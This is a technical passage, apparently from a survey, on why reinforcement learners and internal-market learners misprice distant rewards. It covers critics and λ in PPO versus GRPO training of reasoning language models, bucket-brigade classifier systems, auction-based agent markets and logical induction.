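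An agent's behaviour depends more on the order of its value estimates than on their level. If one route takes 990 steps and another takes 1,000, adding 50 to both values leaves the better route on top, but an error of 15 in the second value alone can reverse the choice. Discounting makes the differences between values tiny. With γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a state 1,000 steps away is worth 0.3677 and a state 1,001 steps away is worth 0.3673. A critic with errors larger than that difference may not distinguish a step toward the goal from a step away from it.

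An agent in this position may wander as if the goal had little value, even if its critic overestimates that value. The low success rates of 1-step learners are therefore weak evidence of neglect in the strict sense, because they can result from underestimation, overestimation or a failure to rank actions correctly.

A test on the combination lock could distinguish these errors. It would add a bonus of 100 for reaching the last state and retrain the learners. With γ = 1, every correct value would rise by 100. If the estimates for the first state rose by only 60 on average over many runs, the learners would be neglecting the distant reward. If the estimates rose by 100 on average but varied widely, the problem would be noise. If they changed by amounts unrelated to the bonus, they would not depend on the distant reward at all. None of the four studies reports such a test.

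## Value models in the training of language models

Training a language model to reason involves chains of steps as long as those in the combination lock. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly compared training with and without a critic on such tasks.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The model may write thousands of tokens about a mathematics problem before a program checks its final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one (−1 in some experiments), and 0 for every earlier token. Developers usually set γ = 1, so the objective gives the final reward full weight even at the first token.

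Training makes a token more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better things went after the token than the critic had estimated beforehand. *Generalized advantage estimation* calculates this from the TD errors:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

V(t) is the critic's estimate just before token t. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the model writes a certain token, but the final answer is wrong and earns a reward of 0. With λ = 0, the token's advantage is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and training makes the token more likely. With λ = 1, the later estimates cancel out, so the advantage is the actual reward minus the first estimate, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and training makes the token less likely.

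*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) uses these advantages and limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Its critic is usually about as large as the language model itself. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

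In GRPO, if one answer in four is correct, each of its tokens gets an advantage of 1.7, and each token in the other three gets −0.6. GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so it has no critic errors to propagate. But it gives a decisive step the same credit as a useless paragraph in the same answer, and it needs several answers to every prompt.

GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but almost as well when λ was 1. The paper also suggests that critics will be poor because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes partial text weak evidence about the final reward.

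### A critic that undervalued early text

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO failed on long reasoning tasks. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the usual settings, its answers soon became much shorter and less accurate. The program that checked the answers was unlikely to prefer short ones, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

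They traced the problem to how the critic was initialized. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a *reward model*, which is trained to score complete answers. Such a model tends to give unfinished text a low score, and the earlier the text breaks off, the lower the score. As a critic, it therefore undervalued early text, and its estimates rose as an answer grew, which gave early tokens unwarranted positive advantages.

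An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour short answers. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time if it stops after 200 tokens and 50% of the time if it continues to 2,000. The critic's estimate is only 0.1 at token 200 and rises steadily to 0.5 at token 2,000.

| Choice at token 200 | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 | Average advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Continue | 0.004 | 0.4 |

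Stopping earns 0.3 on average, which is 0.2 more than the critic's estimate. Continuing earns more, but with λ = 0.95 its advantage depends mostly on the critic's next few dozen estimates, which barely rise. Training therefore favours stopping, the worse choice. With λ = 1, the critic's low estimate raises the advantage of both choices equally, so training favours continuing.

This is neglect in the strict sense, because the critic undervalued text far from the reward and the policy moved toward answers that ended too soon. The low estimates came from the reward model, and bootstrapping let them influence which action training favoured.

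Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They first trained the critic on the actual rewards of answers from a fixed policy, so that its estimates were reasonable before the policy began to change. They then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets throughout training and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call this *decoupled* estimation.

The reported score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the two changes, because the first score was measured with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the second with a limit of about 16,000. The results at the shorter limit were as follows.

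| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| Critic pretraining, without decoupling | 29.4 |
| Critic pretraining and decoupling | 41.9 |

At the longer limit, the full method scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

The row without decoupling probably describes a run in which both the critic and the policy used λ = 1, because three of its four scores match those of such a run in another test. Its 12.5-point deficit therefore probably doesn't measure the effect of a lower λ in the critic's targets. In the other test, the critic's λ stayed at 1 and the policy scored 34.3 with λ = 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99 and 29.4 with 1. These results suggest that the policy benefited from some bootstrapping once its critic had learned from actual rewards.

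After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1 with 100, but only 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic began to overfit.

### How the final reward fades

The other problem they identified is that the final reward has little direct effect on early tokens. In generalized advantage estimation, a reward d tokens later has a weight of λᵈ. With λ = 0.95, the weight is about 0.006 at 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. The critic's targets have the same weights if they use the same λ.

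A γ of 0.95 would produce the same numbers, but a low γ removes the missing weight entirely, while a low λ shifts it to the critic's estimates for later tokens. If those estimates are correct, the target is correct too. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that a perfect critic leaves the policy's training unbiased even when λ is below 1.

Repeated updates can also carry the reward back to early tokens. With λ = 0.95, a critic's target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average. Suppose the critic matches all its targets exactly in each round of training and then calculates new ones. For a token 1,000 steps from the end, the actual reward has less than 1% of the weight in the critic's estimate after 30 rounds, about half after 50 and more than 99% after 70. At 10,000 steps, the reward's weight takes about 500 rounds to reach half.

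The loss is therefore temporary in principle, like the delay in the ten-state chain, but in practice fading rewards can still make a critic slow to learn and biased. Errors can build up, as they did in the robot tasks. The policy also keeps changing, so an early token's estimate may reflect how the model used to finish its answers. If the model has already stopped writing long answers, the critic has few examples from which to learn their value.

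The best evidence that this matters comes from the same team's next system, *VAPO*. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined critic pretraining, decoupling and five other changes to PPO, then removed each change in turn. The table shows the changes that concern the critic or λ.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without adjusting the policy's λ to answer length | 45 |
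| Without decoupling | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The team attributes the drop in score without decoupling to fading rewards. The three changes discussed above mattered most, since removing any one of the other four lowered the score by only 5 to 14 points. A critic-free method related to GRPO scored 50 on the same model.

A critic that learns from its own estimates can also seem much more accurate than it is. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound training method should have brought it close to a perfect score. When the critic's targets used λ = 0.99, the critic soon predicted almost all the variation in them, but the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's previous estimates, so the critic could match them easily even when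 those estimates were wrong about the reward. Training became more stable when the critic learned from the final reward alone. In the combination lock, small TD errors similarly hid large Q errors.

Some of the critic's estimates in this experiment also fell outside the possible range of 0 to 1, as the 1-step learner's did in the giant maze. When Qi and colleagues forced all estimates into that range, the model's score was nearly perfect even with λ = 0.99.

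Some critic failures have causes other than bootstrapping. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces instability to how developers handle answers that exceed the length limit and to rewards that are much noisier for some prompts than for others.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. *VAPO* therefore sets the policy's λ according to the number of tokens in the answer, H:

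λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which equals αH. An advantage therefore looks ahead over a constant fraction of the answer instead of a constant number of tokens. For a token that is a fraction f of the answer away from the end, the final reward has a weight of about

e^(−f/α)

which does not depend on H. VAPO uses α = 0.05. When a tenth of the answer remains, the final reward has a weight of about 0.13 whether the answer has 400 tokens or 10,000. With λ fixed at 0.95, the weight is also 0.13 in the short answer, but it is practically zero in the long one.

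With α = 0.05, the constant weight on the final reward is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the first token, where f is 1. The policy therefore learned to choose early tokens almost entirely from the critic's estimates at later tokens, and the model still reached 60 on AIME. That critic had been trained on actual final rewards, so the final reward's tiny weight in an early token's advantage does not prove that the policy neglects the outcome.

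Later experiments mostly used larger values of α. Qi and colleagues found that α = 0.4 trained faster than λ = 1 and held its score on new problems better than a fixed λ of 0.99. Venkatraman and colleagues chose λ ≈ 0.99989, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, this value did significantly better than λ = 1, although they ran each version only twice. They argue that many earlier comparisons missed this range because they tested nothing between values such as 0.95 and 1.

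Adjusting λ does not consistently help. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, length-adjusted λ scored 38.9, λ = 1 scored 38.8 and GRPO scored 38.1. The paper's own method scored 41.0. It bootstraps only where the model writes a token to which it had given a low probability, which often marks the start of a new reasoning step. Most tokens carry little information, so an estimate after each one can add error without adding much evidence.

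In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) describe another way that λ can affect length, even without a badly initialised critic. With λ = 0.95, the final reward mainly affects the last 20 or so tokens, but the version of PPO they analyse averages the training signal over the whole answer. A final error of −1 is then about −0.02 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.002 in one of 10,000. Training therefore penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, and it rewards short correct answers more than long ones. In this account, fading rewards can make answers longer or shorter, depending on how often the model succeeds. The researchers also calculate that with λ = 1, the effect of the critic's errors can grow in proportion to answer length, so removing bootstrapping has a drawback too.

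Setting λ = 1 also worked outside DeepSeek's experiment. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes one project that found ordinary PPO stable with λ = 1 and another in which PPO with λ = 1 clearly outperformed GRPO. Researchers who abandoned critics because of results at λ = 0.95 may therefore have been reacting to a poor choice of λ.

### When a critic is worth having

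Interest in critics revived in 2026 as developers began training agents on longer tasks. An agent may use a computer for dozens of turns before it earns a reward, and some environments allow only one attempt at each task, so GRPO has no other attempts to compare it with. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an improved critic to learn from one attempt per task. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also learns from one attempt per task, but it compares rewards across different tasks instead of using a critic.

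*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs varied in task length, amount of bootstrapping and *batch size*, which is the number of attempts averaged before each policy update.

Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise but not bias. To predict the effect on training, Wei and colleagues measure how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a batch of size B, the expected match is about

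c/√(1 + ν/B)

where c is the match that remains after averaging away all the noise, and ν measures the noise. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic can lower both.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With a batch of 100, PPO's updates are better, at 0.57 against 0.45. With a batch of 4,096, GRPO's are better, at 0.95 against 0.79. They are equal at a batch size of about 433. PPO's bias is the same at every batch size, but it matters more as the batch grows.

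Wei and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole (Pendulum) and making a jointed figure run (HalfCheetah). They also trained language models on mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and on computer tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Every task gave a single reward at the end. The PPO learners used VAPO's formula with α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51, respectively, at the first step. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO matched or beat PPO.

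| Task | Heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) | Moderate (α = 0.5) | Light (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 | Ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | Ahead from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
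| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | Ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO stayed ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO stayed ahead | PPO stayed ahead |
| Mathematics | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Computer tasks | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

PPO mostly improved relative to GRPO as the tasks became longer, the opposite of what we would expect if critics were generally bad at long horizons. Longer tasks add noise, which makes a critic's noise reduction more valuable. Even with heavy bootstrapping, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake PPO in the shortest version of Pendulum and 65,536 in the longest. The exception was HalfCheetah with heavy bootstrapping, where GRPO caught up at a smaller batch size with 200 actions than with 25.

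In the mathematics results, heavy bootstrapping helped when attempts were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. With a batch of 16, heavily bootstrapped PPO scored 44.7%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO. With the same amount of bootstrapping and a batch of 1,024, PPO scored 46.3%, compared with 48.3% for GRPO.

On the computer tasks with a batch of 512, the two PPO learners scored 37.5% and 38.8%, compared with 32.9% for GRPO. With a batch of 2,048, all three scored about 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

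A critic takes computing power to train, but it can reduce the number of attempts a developer needs. Moderately bootstrapped PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, and it took an estimated 91 GPU hours instead of 342. Those figures exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computing.

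These results support critics more clearly than they support bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 did almost exactly as well as PPO with light bootstrapping, so the critic was useful there mainly as an estimate to subtract from the actual reward. Wei and colleagues also trained every critic with λ = 1 and gave it information that the policy could not see, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The policies with λ below 1 therefore learned partly from later valuations by critics that had been trained on the final reward.

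## Learning systems built as internal markets

In the language-model experiments, a single critic valued every state. A learning system can instead contain many small programs that buy and sell the right to act, and the prices they pay serve as value estimates. Such a system is literally a speculative value learner, because each program earns most of its income by reselling that right. Researchers have built these systems since the 1980s and have found several ways in which they misprice distant rewards.

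### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a market made of if-then rules. Each rule has a *strength*, which serves as both its rating and its money. When several rules fit the current situation, each makes a bid:

bid = c × specificity × strength

Here c is a constant such as 1/8 or 1/4, and a rule with a more detailed condition has higher specificity. The highest bidders act. Each pays its bid to the rules that set up the situation, then receives payment from the rules that act next. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it.

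Suppose that rules A, B and C always act in that order, and that C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule bids a quarter of its strength, and each starts with a strength of 40, so all three bid 10. On the first run, C pays 10 to B and receives 100. Its strength rises to 130, so its next bid is 32.5. A and B each pay 10 and receive 10, so their strengths stay the same. B gains on the second run, when C pays it 32.5, and A gains only on the third.

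| Runs completed | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15.6 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 94.9 |
| 20 | 91.8 | 97.8 | 99.7 |

All three bids approach 100, which is the correct value without discounting. With these numbers, each run changes a rule's bid b by

b ← b + ¼[reward + next rule's bid − b]

This is the TD(0) update with a step size of 1/4 and γ = 1, except that the bids also decide which rule acts. The known convergence proofs for TD learning don't cover this competition between rules, so they don't automatically apply.

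The bucket brigade has the same delay as TD. Holland acknowledged that a reward takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps back. In a chain of 50 rules with the same settings, the first rule's bid would take about 200 runs to get halfway to its correct value.

### Bridges across long chains

Long chains soon became a recognised problem. *Bucket Brigade Performance* (Riolo, 1987) studied them, and *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) also considered cases where many rules act between rewards. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (Wilson, 1987) warned that the bucket brigade might not reinforce long sequences adequately. It proposed a hierarchy of modules, much like the subgoals in recent robot experiments, to keep each chain of payments short even when the whole sequence of actions was long.

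Holland thought the problem was less serious than it looked, because some rules could act as bridges. His example is a plan for going home. The detailed steps depend on where the car is and which errands need doing, but one general "going home" rule stays active from start to finish. Because it is still active when the reward arrives, it gains strength at once. The next time the plan begins, it passes more strength to the rule that activated it at the start. That first rule therefore benefits on the second run, however many steps separate it from the reward.

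A bridge helps the bucket brigade in roughly the way a longer target helps TD learning, and it has a similar weakness. The "going home" rule pays the same amount for starting the plan whether that particular start makes the journey take one hour or three. To distinguish those starts, the system would need either more specific bridges or the slow chain of detailed rules. It also has to discover useful bridges. Holland expected it to do this with a genetic algorithm, which creates new rules by varying successful ones.

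Another solution, *profit sharing*, does not rely on resale. It divides each reward among all the rules that have acted since the previous reward, and is related to Monte Carlo learning. *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* reports that profit sharing needs more memory than the bucket brigade but typically performs clearly better. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* tested a hybrid that added backward averaging and combined rules into larger units, and found improvements in limited experiments.

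Wilson's later system, XCS, dropped the auction in 1995. It updates its predictions much as Q-learning does and favours rules that predict their payoffs accurately, even when those payoffs are low. In the early 2000s Alwyn Barry found that XCS still had trouble with fairly long chains, even in simple environments. One reason was its fixed tolerance for error. With a common choice of settings, the final reward is 1,000, γ is 0.71 and the system treats errors below 10 as negligible. A state 15 steps from the reward is then worth only about 6, so a rule that predicted no reward there would still count as accurate. Barry got XCS to handle longer chains by making the tolerance proportional to the payoff.

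XCS's failure came from comparing a discounted value with an undiscounted tolerance. A learner can use the correct γ and still ignore distant rewards if some other part of the system treats small numbers as zero.

### Property rights and the Hayek machine

In Holland's market, several rules can act at the same time and share the payments, so a rule may receive money for a situation it did little to create. Holland discusses a "parasite", a rule that sends the message that activates a later rule but doesn't make the change in the world that the later rule needs. The parasite usually loses money, because the later rule's condition also checks for that change, and the later rule stays inactive without it. Without that check, the later rule would pay the parasite as much as a rule that had made the change.

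Jürgen Schmidhuber's versions from the late 1980s let agents set their own bids and required that trading neither create nor destroy money. In the *Hayek machine*, which Eric Baum introduced in 1996, one agent at a time owns the right to act and collect rewards. It sells this right to the highest bidder, and agents that run out of money disappear. Under these rules, a group of agents that trade only with each other can gain money overall only if the environment pays the group more.

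Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported the best-known results in 2000. Starting from random programs, their market learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, which takes hundreds of moves. The competing methods they tried solved the problem only for stacks of at most eight blocks. The market also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. Long chains of resale therefore don't always prevent learning. But these agents were programs, so one agent could learn a rule such as "move the next block into place" and apply it at any height, which a state in a TD table can't do.

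### An auction with a theorem

Baum had noticed that an agent's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action, but nobody had proved that self-interested agents would make such bids. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) found a set of rules under which bidding this way is an equilibrium.

They use a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an agent values the right to act at 0.6 and its strongest rival bids 0.4, the agent pays 0.4 whether it bids 0.5 or 5. Its own bid affects only whether it wins, so it can do no better than to bid its true value. The winner's profit is

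r + γ × (highest bid at the next state) − (second-highest bid at this state)

The previous owner receives the highest bid, but the winner pays only the second-highest. An agent with no close rival could therefore bid an enormous amount without paying more, which would inflate the value of every earlier state. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they give every agent at least one *clone* that can perform the same action. The two highest bids are then equal in equilibrium, so each winner pays exactly what the previous owner receives.

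According to the theorem, if all the agents in a cloned market bid their optimal Q-values, no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, and the winning agents choose the best actions for the system as a whole. Each agent needs to consider only its profit on the current step, so this is another case where one-step reasoning supports correct long-run values.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will learn those bids. Other equilibria can exist, particularly without clones. Suppose two agents value the right to act at 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the agent with the less valuable action keeps winning.

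Chang and colleagues tested this on a chain in which the agents had to move right five times to earn a reward of 0.8. They compared three payment rules, each with and without clones.

| Price the winner pays | Amount the previous owner receives | Bids without clones | Bids with clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Near 0 | Closest to the correct values |
| Highest bid | Highest bid | Near 0 | Reward spread along the chain, less accurately |
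| Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Near the correct values, with bubbles | Near the correct values, with bubbles |

The bids near zero clearly underweight the reward, which was only five steps away. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen in the first row. Suppose that at every state, the best agent's only rival bids half as much. In the last state, the best agent values the right to act at 0.8 but pays 0.4. The previous agent can therefore expect only 0.4, so it bids 0.4 and pays 0.2. Three states before that, in the first state of the chain, the best bid is down to 0.05. A clone of the best agent would have bid 0.8 in the last state, and the full value would have passed back to the previous agent.

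This loss is as regular as discounting, but weak competition among buyers causes it. A single TD learner doesn't have this problem, because it passes back its whole estimate instead of the lowest bid that would win an auction.

In the versions with bubbles, the bids were close to the correct values, but the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. When many actions have similar values, a small overbid can lead to the wrong action.

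### Deep and wide markets

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the Hayek machine and its relatives as *deep markets*, in which a single good, the right to act on the whole state, passes through a sequence of owners.

They also propose a *wide market*, in which the state consists of many goods. An agent might buy iron ore and turn it into steel without valuing anything else. This lets agents specialise and work at the same time, as companies do. But setting prices becomes much harder, because the value of one good can depend on owning another. Finding a consistent set of prices is often computationally intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure finds one.

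Prices in such a network follow the same kind of recursion as values in reinforcement learning. Suppose a mine sends 60% of its ore to a smelter that pays 10 a unit and 40% to one that pays 5, and a tenth of the ore disappears on the way. A unit of ore at the mine is worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) = 7.2

This is a Bellman equation with the shipping shares as the policy, the surviving fraction as γ, and the smelters' prices as the values of the next states. If the mine sends everything to the first smelter, the ore's value rises to 9, just as a better policy raises the value of a state. When a factory turns one good into several others, a matrix of conversion rates replaces γ.

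The recursion follows from the accounting once the network and the final buyers' preferences are fixed. Correct prices can therefore pass through any number of resales, as correct values can in TD learning, but this doesn't guarantee that traders with limited money and information will find those prices.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for any neural network of a common type, there is a deep market that computes the same outputs. Their proof concerns what the market computes after training. The market would learn by redistributing wealth, not by the method that trains neural networks. They also conjecture that wide markets would be much more effective than deep ones, and that markets could help with search and with adjusting the amount of computation to the problem. The paper reports no experiments.

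### When the best-informed bidder has no money

In the deep market, an agent can't bid more than it owns:

actual bid = min(intended bid, wealth)

Under this rule, agents with bad judgement lose money, so their later bids count for less. The economists Blume and Easley describe the same effect in ordinary markets, where accurate traders grow richer and prices come to reflect their views. But wealth also depends on luck and on how long an agent has been trading, so the rule can also deny influence to an agent that is right.

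Suppose four agents must act in turn to earn a reward of 100, with no discounting, and each correctly values its state at 100. The third agent has a wealth of 20 and the other three have 200 each. No agent outside these four bids more than 10.

| Agent | Wealth | Most it can bid | Payment it receives from the next agent or the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Second | 200 | 100 | 20 |
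| Third | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The table shows the payments once the second agent has learned not to pay more than it will receive. It can afford to bid 100 but would lose 80 each time, so it bids 20, and the first agent receives only 20. One agent that performs poorly near the end of the chain therefore lowers the price of every earlier state.

In this example the problem soon disappears, because the third agent pays 20, receives 100 and can bid the full amount on the next run. The underpricing lasts longer when rewards are rare. Suppose the fourth agent's action earns 1,000 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise. The right to act is still worth 100 on average, and the agent still bids 100. If it starts with 200, it has an 81% chance of losing twice in a row and going broke. The next-highest bidder then takes its place and may offer only 10 for the same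 state. Even an agent that starts with 1,000 and bids correctly has a 35% chance of losing its first ten bids and all its money.

A more cautious agent would bid less than 100 and survive longer, but its low bids would also underprice the state. The cap can never raise a bid, so if the agents' valuations are correct, any error it causes is underpricing. The cap is one of the few mechanisms in internal markets that always push agents toward neglecting long-horizon consequences.

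An optional rule could add to the problem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner a small rent on its wealth at every step, to stop agents from holding out for a better price. With a rent of 1%, an agent that kept control for 100 steps while completing a slow plan would lose 63% of its wealth before any reward arrived. The market would therefore favour quick plans even if the objective did not discount at all.

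### Logical induction

The most complete theory of an internal market concerns beliefs rather than actions. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In their system, each statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's current probability for that statement. A slow process that keeps proving theorems acts as the collector, because it settles what shares are worth and never resells them.

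A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some power of n. It exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay below some fixed limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.50 forever, a trader could buy one share every day. Once a proof appeared, each new purchase would bring a certain profit of 0.50, and the total would grow without limit.

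Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day, it combines the orders of a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and then looks for prices at which the combined orders could gain almost nothing. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined orders could too, so these prices prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it.

This condition has strong consequences for resale. Let φₙ be a statement that the reasoner considers on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

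Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's price thus comes to equal today's expectation of the later price, however far ahead f(n) is, provided that f itself is not too hard to compute. This is the logical inductor's version of the law of iterated expectations. If the reasoner can tell that it will later assign a probability of 0.8, it learns to assign 0.8 now.

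The reasoner can also learn to price statements correctly long before they are proved, even if the delays keep growing. Suppose that a simple program writes out a series of true statements, one per day, whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. The price of the nth statement on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares, wait for each proof and repeat this forever.

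### How long the limit can take

All these results show that, for any margin of error, the prices eventually stay within it, but they put no limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that for any logical inductor that reasons about ordinary computations, no computable formula gives in advance how long the price of a provable statement will take to come within a chosen distance of 1. Such a formula could be used to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general.

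A logical inductor's prices on early days can be arbitrarily bad. Replacing the first million days of prices with random numbers would still leave a logical inductor, because a finite number of errors allows only a finite profit. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular question has a sensible price on any particular day.

Slow answers also weaken the guarantees against bias. A reasoner's average error on a series of questions is guaranteed to shrink to zero if it can learn the answer to each question before it must price the next. If each answer takes 1,000 days, this guarantee covers questions at least 1,000 days apart, so each such series provides only about one correction every three years. If the reasoner must price new questions before learning earlier answers, its average error must still keep returning close to zero, but it can become large in between.

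Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 1, 10, 100 and more statements, in which the statements in each group are either all true or all false. If nobody can predict which, a price of 0.50 is correct for each statement. But if a group of a billion statements turns out to be true, the reasoner will have assigned 50% to a billion true statements. This would look like severe bias, even though no efficient reasoner could have done better. Measuring neglect from a few large, slow outcomes has the same problem.

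Budgets also make mispricing harder to correct on questions that take a long time to settle. A trader with a budget of 1 can buy two shares at 0.50, each certain to pay 1. But if the proof takes 1,000 days, the trader may have to wait that long to buy more, because its money is tied up, as in an ordinary prediction market. The delay can keep a series of questions mispriced for a very long time, though not forever.

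### Which market failures carry over

The rules of an internal market determine which of the failures of asset markets it can have.

| Failure | Auctions for the right to act | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble that grows forever | Impossible if episodes end and trade creates no money | Impossible, because prices stay between 0 and 1 |
| Resale premium from disagreement | Possible, because low bidders cannot bet against the winner | Traders can sell short, so pessimists can push prices down |
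| Endless excess volatility | Possible if agents keep changing | Impossible, because each price converges |
| Money tied up in distant bets | Limited, because owners can resell after one step | Possible until the question is settled |
| Good traders with too little money | Possible when bids depend on wealth | Possible for a finite but unlimited time |

A logical inductor's prices must converge because a trader could profit from endless swings. If a price kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60, the trader could buy at the bottom, sell at the top and gain 0.20 each time. Real markets lack this guarantee partly because companies keep changing, while the truth of a mathematical statement doesn't.

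The resale premium is the most likely cause of overpricing in an auction-based learner. An agent that keeps overbidding will eventually go broke, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market keeps admitting new agents and gives each some starting money. A steady supply of overbidding newcomers could therefore keep prices too high.

Internal markets can therefore err in both directions. Most of the causes come from dividing the system into separate buyers, so they aren't reasons to expect neglect in an ordinary TD learner. The exception is the delay in the bucket brigade, which comes from the update rule it shares with TD learning.

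There is very little evidence on which errors would dominate in a large system. Chang and colleagues' chain took five steps to complete. Their largest task had 240,000 possible images, but the agents needed only two actions to rotate and shift each one before a fixed program classified it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. The block-stacking market from 2000 handled much longer sequences, but its problems had a simple repeating structure. Researchers have tested ordinary critics at far larger scales than any of these experiments, on a billion steps of robot data and on 65,536-token computer tasks.

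## Design choices that correct the errors, and what they cost

Longer targets propagate distant rewards back faster but add noise, and an auction rule that prevents underbidding can allow bubbles. Each remedy therefore suits only some causes of mispricing.

| Cause of mispricing | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards travel back slowly | Return redistribution | Much faster learning on small tasks, modest gains on Atari games | Needs a good predictor of the final reward |
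| Small errors build up along a chain of estimates | n-step targets, action chunks, hierarchies | Large gains on long robot tasks | More noise, or slower reactions |
| A critic learns from its own bad estimates | Training the critic with λ = 1 | Large gains in language-model training | Noisier targets |
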